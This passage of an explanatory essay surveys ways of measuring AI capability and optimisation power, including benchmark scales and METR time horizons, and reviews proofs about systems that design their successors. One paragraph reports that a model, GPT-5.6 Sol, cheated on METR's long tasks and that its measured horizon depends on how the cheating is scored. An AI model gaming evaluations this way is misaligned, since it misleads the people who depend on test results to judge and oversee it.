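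The paper's preferred solution is to drop the sixth condition and use a proposal by Scott Garrabrant. The proposal uses a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities away from the default. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high, so a system gets no credit for disturbance beyond that minimum. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to the default level.

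Garrabrant's score meets the other five conditions. It measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the good one to 75% scores about 0.2 bits, and raising it to 99% scores about 2.3 bits.

As written, however, the formula gives an infinite score to any system that guarantees the best outcome, whether there are two possible outcomes or 1,024. Comparing the distributions in the opposite order would bring the score for 1,024 outcomes back to 10 bits, but adding hopeless outcomes would then raise it again. Either way, the score still requires a default distribution and doesn't account for how much compute the system used.

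### Robustness and difficulty

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. We can then ask how wide the starting range is, how small the target set is, and how large a disturbance the system can absorb.

This definition doesn't require us to imagine what would have happened without the optimiser, and we can test it by disturbing the system and watching what happens. An AI research system is robust in this sense if it still produces a good model after someone removes part of its data or breaks some of its code. But the definition gives no single score, and it covers very simple systems, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley wherever someone drops it. It also leaves out the resources needed to reach the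 target.

One can also try to measure the problem instead of the solver, which is closer to what Bostrom calls recalcitrance. In 2014, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, defined difficulty as follows:

Difficulty = the minimum, over all programs that solve the problem, of program length in bits + log₂(running time)

The two terms reflect two ways of solving a problem. A program can search exhaustively, which takes little code but a long time, or it can already contain the answer, which makes it longer but faster. The formula treats one extra bit of program as equal to doubling the running time. This is reasonable because picking out one of 1,024 options takes about ten bits of program, and ten doublings of running time are enough to test them all.

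A program could cheat by printing an answer that somebody else had found. The definition prevents this by requiring a proof that the answer is correct. One of the paper's examples is to find the x between −1 and 1 that gives the highest value of 3x² + x. Besides printing the answer, x = 1, the program has to show that the maximum must lie at one of the ends or where the slope is zero, at x = −1/6, and that the value at x = 1 is the highest of the three.

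Alpcan and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on this difficulty. Apart from a constant, it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of options plus a term for the work of listing them, because exhaustive search is always available. It also cannot exceed the length of the shortest answer with its proof, again apart from a constant. The lower limit grows with the logarithm of the length of the problem's description, because any proof has to take the whole description into account.

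This deals well with Legg's objection. A vast space with a simple slope has a short proof, so its difficulty is low, and extra hopeless options add little difficulty if a short argument rules them all out. It also counts running time, but not memory or the number of processors. The paper leaves open how anyone with limited time and computing power could estimate the difficulty of real problems.

Applying the measure to AI design would be much harder still. It requires a formula for the function to be maximised and a proof that an answer is the best to within a chosen precision. No one can write down a formula for how capable a new architecture will be after training, and a company needs only a better successor, not the best possible one. The measure also takes the minimum over all possible programs, so it gives the difficulty for the best solver that could exist. Progress along a chain of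 designers depends instead on how hard the problem is for the current designer, and whether its successor would find the next problem easier.

### From bits to better designers

According to *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only". Calculating with them would require units, including one for optimisation power. Yudkowsky's bits do not fit that term, because they are calculated from the outcome, while optimisation power in Bostrom's ratio means the effort put in. A year of fruitless research would count as optimisation power for Bostrom but might score zero bits.

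Even with an agreed prior and a fixed budget, the number of bits would not determine the rate of improvement. Suppose a designer tests 1,024 randomly chosen designs and keeps the best, which is about 10 bits of selection. Its successor can test 2,048 in the same time, or about 11 bits. The value of the extra bit depends on how good designs are distributed. If ability rises by one point each time designs become twice as rare, the extra bit is worth one point. If ability rises by 10% each time, the best of 1,024 is about 2.6 times as good as an ordinary design, and the best of 2,048 is about 2.9 times as good. If half of all designs are within 1% of the best, the extra bit is worth almost nothing.

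We would also need to know how much a better design speeds up the next search. A successor that is 10% better at writing code might test 10% more designs, or twice as many, or no more than before because the tests still need the same chips. We therefore cannot convert bits of optimisation measured on one problem into a measure of the ability to design a better designer, and we cannot yet use any of these measures to calculate Bostrom's ratio.

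## Whether cognitive capability can be put on a scale

A score in bits covers one result on one problem, but intelligence usually means doing well at many different problems. In 2006 Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that covers every problem a computer could pose. They describe each problem as an environment in which a system repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a reward. The total reward always lies between 0 and 1. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, gives the formula:

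Intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V, added up over all computable environments

V is the system's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

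Nobody can calculate this score exactly. To be sure of K, we would have to check that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for distinguishing a program that will never finish from one that needs more time. An estimate could be enough, since a finite number of environments determines nearly all of the score. But K also depends on the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language for which we write the programs.

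Legg and Hutter thought we could just pick a machine, because switching to another changes every K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But they cautioned that the choice could affect how two systems compare. A 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Hibbard proved that the choice of machine can let a single environment dominate the score. For any environment, he constructs a machine on which a one-bit program generates it, which gives it half of all the possible weight. Every other working program on that machine has to start with a long row of zeros. Suppose the favoured environment is noughts and crosses, and the row has eleven zeros. All other environments together then have a weight of less than a thousandth. A system that earns the full reward at noughts and crosses and nothing anywhere else scores 0.5, so it ranks above a system that earns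 99% of the reward at noughts and crosses and the full reward everywhere else, which scores less than 0.496.

Weighting environments equally does not solve the problem. Hibbard also studied a finite version of the measure in which no environment ever returns to an earlier state and all environments of the same size count equally. Every system then gets the same score, much as in the "no free lunch" theorem. Anyone designing a useful measure therefore has to decide which environments matter. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, with a minimum and a maximum length, so that they resemble the physical world. That seems sensible, but it is a judgement about our world and doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

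He also points out that longer programs pose harder problems, so they arguably deserve more weight. The weighting matters for self-improvement because a world in which the task is to design a better AI system would normally need a very long program, so skill at that task would hardly affect the Legg–Hutter score. Because the score cannot exceed 1, a chain of designers that starts at 0.5 has room for only seven successive gains of 10%.

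A scale without a ceiling has a different problem. If every successor scores at least one point more than its designer, the chain must eventually pass any given system, because repeatedly adding one eventually exceeds any ordinary number. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, sees no reason why intelligence has to work that way. He imagines a master designer that spends eternity making systems, each much more intelligent than the last, but deliberately keeps all of them less intelligent than itself. His alternative uses the infinite counting numbers of set theory, the first of which is larger than every finite number. The master can have that number as its score while the scores of its systems keep rising through the finite numbers and never reach it.

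*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a different kind of measure. As Ord summarises it, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so it is capability per unit of input, where inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and compute. Suppose two programs reach master strength at a new game, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally capable, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

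This captures something that a test of finished skills misses. It also needs a way to weigh one input against another, because the program that needed fewer games might have used ten times as much compute. A company might also train a successor with the same learning method on a hundred times as much data. The successor would be no more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but it could still be a much better designer.

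### Ranks and distances

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the result would be only an ordinal scale, which puts systems in order. To decide whether progress is speeding up, we need a cardinal scale, on which the differences or ratios between scores also have a meaning. Chess ratings seem to provide one, since each 100 points of lead on the Elo scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by 10^(100/400), or about 1.8, ignoring draws. The table shows a program that starts level with an unchanging opponent and gains 100 points every year.

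| Year | Rating gained | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 500 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

Progress in computer chess is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning, but the chance of winning levels off. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds between them. Papers that call this progress "linear" could therefore equally call it exponential. Some conclusions about growth stay the same when the scale changes, but whether a curve is straight or bends upwards depends on the scale.

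The same thing happens with test scores. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues (January 2025) reported a score of 8% for the best model in the paper that introduced the test. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The score rose by 66 percentage points, or about ninefold. The share of wrong answers fell by a factor of about 3.6, and the odds of a right answer rose about 33-fold, from 0.087 to 2.9.

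The two results are not strictly comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools and the models in the 2025 paper did not. Part of the gain therefore comes from the tools, and the two scores can't show how much.

The score cannot rise by another 66 points, since that would take it to 140%. Another 33-fold rise in the odds would bring it to 99%, a gain of only 25 points, and a further one would bring it to 99.97%. A chart of the percentages would show progress slowing almost to a stop, even though the odds kept rising as fast as before. On a test with fifty questions, a system with one wrong answer has odds of 49 to 1. If it gets that question right too, the odds are infinite. Two systems that answer every question correctly therefore cannot be ranked by either percentages or odds.

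Several tests have already reached this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of a test that Chollet introduced in his 2019 paper. If we use odds, small changes in test conditions also have a large effect near the ceiling. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% for the same model with its standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, a difference of almost 600 times in the odds of success.

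### Many benchmarks on one scale

One way around the ceiling is to link easy tests to hard ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which models from different years can be compared. The index is based on item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note. Examiners use this theory to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, it assumes that

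logarithm of the odds of success = ability − difficulty

Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy test, and model B gets 90% on the same test but 10% on a hard one. Model C gets 50% on the hard test. On the easy test, B's odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1, so B is 2.2 units above A (the natural logarithm of 9). By the same reasoning, C is 2.2 units above B. That puts C 4.4 units above A, although the two never took the same test. The scale can be extended upward as long as people keep writing harder tests.

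Ability scores depend on three assumptions. The simplest is a convention that sets the zero point and the size of a point on the scale. The second is that a single number can describe a model's ability across very different tasks. The third, and the easiest to overlook, is the shape of the curve that links ability to success, which determines whether two gains are equally large.

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same test. With the formula above, the second gain in ability is about 9% larger than the first. Another version of item-response theory uses the bell curve instead of log-odds, and with it the second gain is about 18% smaller than the first. Whether progress sped up or slowed down therefore depends on which curve we choose. With enough tests we can check which curve fits the data better, but a good fit would not show that equal steps in ability are equally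 useful for research.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates, but the index still depends on the choice of tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to track what AI services cost at a constant level of quality. When Zhu removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models did change. The estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the headline fall of 0.73. The distances, which we need to detect acceleration, can therefore be unstable even when the ordering is very stable.

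Even the ranking of AI models depends on which tasks count. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Fable 5.1 five points ahead overall on a rival index.

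In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The scale's zero is arbitrary, so this does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 5% better than Astra, which scored 166. We can say that the gap in capability between them is four times as large as the one between Astra and Fable 5.1 only if we accept the assumed curve. Such scores are still useful for detecting when progress speeds up or slows down, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a version of the index.

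### Capability measured in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, time. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work for two hours.

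To find the horizon, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where there are no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing. It runs each AI system about six times on every task and fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task:

logarithm of the odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

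Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, or odds of 4 to 1, and its odds halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 for two-hour tasks and 1 to 1 for four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours.

An average like this can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

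Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. But doubling the time does not have to add a fixed amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, relating human time to difficulty with a curve instead of a straight line. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than the straight line did.

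They also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, the points almost matched METR's chart, which spaces each doubling of the horizon equally. The exponential growth in hours is therefore nearly linear growth in ability when ability is measured in log-odds, as chess ratings are.

### How long the horizon is now, and how far the tasks reach

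*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 48-fold between those dates, or between five and six doublings.

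METR had to add much longer tasks to measure horizons like this. The previous set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026) and, according to The Decoder, only five that take 16 hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described that set as "nearly saturated" early in the year, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a system succeeds at almost every task, the few it fails determine where the curve crosses 50%.

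Small choices in method then have large effects on the measured horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the model a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, a 24-fold difference. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

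The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but it changed the doubling time by at most 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change how long they take to double. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

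Most of the tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with unusually clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's measurements can still be accurate for its own tasks, but they don't show how long a job an AI system can do in other kinds of work.

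Different scales can also give different answers about whether progress has sped up. The horizon's doubling time was 3.6 months in late 2026, close to the earlier figure of about four months, so its growth rate changed little. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models, after pretraining but before any further training, predict a fixed collection of the company's own code. The average prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The two results do not contradict each other, because they cover different models and different skills.

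Even an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence. Ord compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks. Raising its success rate by one percentage point, to 100%, makes the time between failures infinite. Similarly, a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's set, however long they were. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

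### The missing measurement

None of these scales was built to measure the ability to produce a better successor. Some tasks in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), come closer. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, which is part of building a successor. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is evidence of a real weakness, but it covers only one step in the process.

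A general score does not convert easily into research speed. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate. A system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to fix. To estimate the effect on research, we would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves.

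Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. AI systems with a higher score on Epoch AI's index provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort raises the score. Each step has its own rate of return. The index measures only the score at the start and end of the loop, so the same rise could come from better AI researchers, more chips or an unusually good idea.

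A direct test would give designers of different ability the same staff, compute and time, and compare their successors. Suppose a designer that scores 166 produces a successor that scores 174, which then produces one that scores 181 with the same resources. The gain has shrunk from eight points to seven. But if a point near 180 adds more to research ability than a point near 170, the smaller gain could still bring the next improvement sooner.

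## What has been proved about systems that design other systems

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to answer some questions about designers by proof rather than measurement. They define a designer and its successor precisely, then prove what any such pair can or cannot do. The oldest of these questions is whether a machine can build another at least as complex as itself.

### Von Neumann's threshold

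In the late 1940s John von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He concluded that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while one above that level can build others at least as complex as itself. He thought the process could then become "explosive".

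He never defined this kind of complexity precisely, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. He described it as "the potentiality to do things" and did not work out where the threshold lies.

He did design a machine that reproduces, made up of three parts and a tape. The constructor builds whatever machine a tape describes, using loose components from its surroundings. The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller has the tape copied, has the constructor build a machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, the offspring can reproduce in the same way. If the tape also describes a fourth part, the offspring will have that part even though its parent lacked it, and will pass it on to its own offspring.

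So no general law prevents a machine from building a more complex one. But the constructor only follows instructions, so the description of the fourth part must come from elsewhere. Random changes to the tape could produce it, though a change that damages one of the three core parts leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Writing a good description is the design problem, and von Neumann's construction does not show how hard that is.

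Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving AI has a similar "introspection threshold", meaning that a system can keep modifying itself without human help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the results to change itself. Such programs can exist because a program can contain and use a full description of its own code, which follows from Kleene's recursion theorem. The simplest example is a program that prints its own source code. Zhang and colleagues add a simulator, an evaluator and a modifier to this self-description, and prove that in their model the resulting program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes.

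A finite series can be extremely long, so this proof does not establish anything about speed. The conjecture gives only a necessary condition for improvement. A system above the threshold might still not improve, because improvement depends on how well it evaluates and modifies itself.

Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models lack the complete access to themselves that the conjecture requires. That may not matter much when the loop runs through an AI company, because the company has the weights, training code and test results on its own computers. Staff and AI agents can read them there even if no model can inspect itself.

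### A designer that is certain about its successor

A theorem that Alexander proved in 2019 seems to support the opposite conclusion. It concerns truthful systems, meaning systems that know only true things. If one truthful system creates another without help, and knows both the successor's code and that the successor is truthful, then the creator must score higher than the successor on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander 2020) gives a more accessible version of the theorem.

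The scores on Alexander's scale are ordinals, the finite and infinite counting numbers, and they measure how far up a ladder of programs a system's knowledge reaches. A program that prints nothing is at level 0. A program that prints only that program is at level 1, one that prints only the level-1 program is at level 2, and so on. A program that runs forever, printing one program from each finite level in turn, is at the first infinite level. In general, a program is on the ladder if everything it prints is, and its level is the smallest ordinal above the levels of the programs it prints. A system's score is the smallest ordinal above the levels of all the programs it knows to be on the ladder.

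The proof goes as follows:

1. Imagine that the successor spends eternity listing every program that it knows to be on the ladder.
2. The creator knows the successor's code, so it can write a program P that would print exactly this list. It does not have to run the successor to do so.
3. The creator knows that the successor is truthful, so it knows that every program on the list really is on the ladder.
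4. Everything P prints is therefore on the ladder, which means that P is too, and the creator knows this.
5. P's level is the smallest ordinal above everything on the list, which is exactly the successor's score. The creator's score is higher than P's level, so it is higher than the successor's score.

A sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so a chain of such creators has to end. But this does not limit how long the chain can be. If the first creator's score is the first infinite ordinal, the next generation's score could be a billion, and the score could then fall by one per generation for a billion generations.

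Alexander saw the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but claimed only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". One of several ways around the theorem is for two systems to write a successor together, each hiding its part of the code from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the successor, but neither knows all of its code, so the proof does not apply. But if a single system had created both of them, and could work out the code and truthfulness of their joint successor, that system would still have a higher score than the successor.

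It is more realistic to build a successor without being certain it is truthful. A system that knows its own code can print a copy of itself with the same score. This does not contradict the theorem, because a version of Gödel's incompleteness result implies that an idealised system of this kind cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The theorem does not apply to real designers, who test their successors and accept some risk of error.

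The score also doesn't measure how quickly a system thinks. A system "knows" everything it could deduce given unlimited time, so by that standard anyone who has learned the rules of chess knows how to play perfectly. Alexander points out that a successor with a lower score may still be faster and better at solving problems than its creator. Those abilities matter more than the score for designing the next system.

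A successor can also learn about the world after its creation. Alexander replies that if we told the creator everything the successor has observed, the theorem would apply again. But that compares the successor with a better-informed version of its creator, and the creator that designed it may have known much less.

### How much complexity a closed chain can add

Matt Mahoney proved a different kind of limit, which does not require the designer to be certain of anything. In his model, reported in Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), each program in an endless sequence writes the next one, and each does better than the last at a fixed goal. The algorithmic complexity of the nth program (Legg and Hutter's K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it) grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

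If each program writes the next, the first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program. To get the thousandth program, we run the first one, run what it writes, and continue until we reach number 1,000. The number 1,000 takes about ten bits to write down. The millionth program is therefore at most about 20 bits more complex than the first, and the billionth about 30 bits, apart from a small constant for the instructions.

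This works only if the chain is closed, meaning that it takes in no outside information. In the mailing-list exchange *A model of RSI* (2008), Mahoney explained that self-improvement in his sense does not use "external information not available at the start". He did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he also excluded random changes followed by selection against an outside standard. A chain of models is not closed if the company building them trains each one on new data or learns from new experiments.

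Even in a closed chain, a program can become much more capable while its complexity hardly changes. A comment on the forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, after one game against itself and after 10²⁰ games. The two versions have almost the same complexity, because the programs that produce them differ only in the few characters that set the number of games. But only the second version can play Go well without further training. Algorithmic complexity ignores running time, so a strong player has almost the same complexity as the instructions for training it.

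Complexity can also rise without any gain in ability. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner of their contest. The winner is no more complex than the program, even if its biology is intricate. A few million random changes to the organisms would greatly increase their complexity without making any of them fitter.

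Yudkowsky also finds a gap in the argument that closed systems cannot improve because their complexity cannot rise. A program that solves every problem of a certain kind up to a given complexity must itself have about that complexity. But a more complex program does not necessarily solve more problems, since most complex programs solve hardly any.

Yampolskiy sketches a more direct argument. If a system cannot solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the original system could solve it after all. The argument confuses what a system can do now with what it could do through its successors. Yudkowsky compares such reasoning to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

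The bound on complexity does rule out learning some facts by intelligence alone. If somebody tosses a coin and hides the result, no series of ever more intelligent successors can deduce how it landed. A designer that needs such facts has to observe the world.

### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

The strictest way to choose a successor is to require a proof that it is better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that does this. One part of the program works on its tasks, while another searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its assumptions about the environment, and the utility function it should maximise. When the search succeeds, the machine switches to the new program, which can replace all of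 the old code, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every such switch is globally optimal relative to the machine's initial method of searching for proofs. The alternative to switching is to keep searching, and the value of doing so already includes any better program that the search might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore takes those later programs into account.

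The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove is worth making. Some proofs may be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to install the change. Other proofs are impossible or would take more time than the machine has.

Schmidhuber also gives an initial searcher that tries all proof-finding programs and gives shorter ones more time. It takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest of these programs would take alone, but that factor can be enormous. If the programming language has ten instructions and the fastest program is 20 instructions long, the factor is about 10²⁰. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second could take about three million years. The machine could speed up later searches by improving its searcher, but only after finding a proof that lets it do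 so.

The self-modifying agents that people have built rely on tests instead. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic test that always reaches a decision could accept all real improvements and nothing else. They call this test a gate. Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

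1. Suppose that a perfect gate exists, and that the current program outputs 0, so that it scores 0.
2. Write a candidate that runs the gate on itself to find out whether the gate accepts it. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. Let the candidate output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.
4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

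The argument works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as one program can score higher than another. Even the easier task of picking one improvement from a list of proposals is impossible, because the list could consist of the awkward candidate and copies of the current program. Allowing the gate to toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time does not help either. If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the argument rules out.

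The theorem shows that every gate fails on at least one candidate, but not that it fails often. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to construct on purpose, although one still exists. Avoiding only one kind of error is easy, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that accepts only changes with sound proofs, like Schmidhuber's, also avoids this error and is more useful, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. Their theorems do not cover a gate that uses human input.

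A perfect gate is possible if it considers a fixed number of proposals and gives each one a fixed number of steps. It can then run all of them and choose one that scores higher than the current program. The awkward candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes longer than its time limit, so it scores 0.

But the gate is now perfect only for results within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which every accepted change raises the score measured within that limit while the true score falls. The table shows their construction for ten tasks.

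| Accepted changes | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Never solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes the program fast at one more task and unable to do another. No deception of the gate is involved. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but it is an open question how quickly such losses could build up if the designer adapted to the testing schedule. The example shows that programs can get steadily worse even when every test result is perfectly reliable, but it is artificial and does not show how often this happens in practice.

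### Models that learn from their own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a loop with no test, in which each language model learns to imitate the output of the one before. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to its training text. A perfectly trained model therefore gives every text the same probability as its predecessor did.

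Imperfect training does change the next model, but not necessarily for the better. Suppose each model copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from its predecessor, and we measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, each round removes 1/N of the diversity. With 100 outputs per round, about half of it is gone after 69 rounds, because an output missing from one sample can never come back. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. Zenil and colleagues stress that their calculation describes pure copying, not the training of neural networks in general.

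A small and shrinking share of outside data can be enough to correct a model's errors. Suppose half of the training data in the first round comes from outside, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. By the 99th round the outside share is 1%, but if we ignore sampling noise, 99% of the original error is gone and the rest keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

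An outside verifier can have a similar effect without outside training data. A Go program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who has won. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, and a timer can show whether a rewritten program is faster. In each case, the model makes the proposals and the verifier determines which ones succeed.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. A successor that learns to imitate all of its answers perfectly will also succeed 20% of the time. If a checker removes the wrong answers first, the successor learns only from correct ones, and its success rate can rise.

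This is consistent with the rule that processing data cannot create new information about the world. Zenil and colleagues explain why using a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. A list of 1,024 positions contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is, but someone who has checked only half the positions has 5.5 bits on average. Checking the rest provides the remaining information without any new data. Similarly, the rules of Go determine which moves are good, but a program needs a great deal of computation to find them.

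Without a verifier, a model may learn to agree with itself instead of to be right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tested this with R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another answers each several times. The most frequent answer counts as correct, even if it is wrong. They ran the method for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and measured its accuracy on separate mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and started to decline in round 9.

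To find out why, Wang and colleagues fitted another small language model to each round's questions and answers, and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. By round 3 the difference had fallen to zero, which suggests that the new material contained almost nothing left to learn. Five other methods showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that such loops can run out of new information within a few rounds, though it does not show that every loop without a verifier must.

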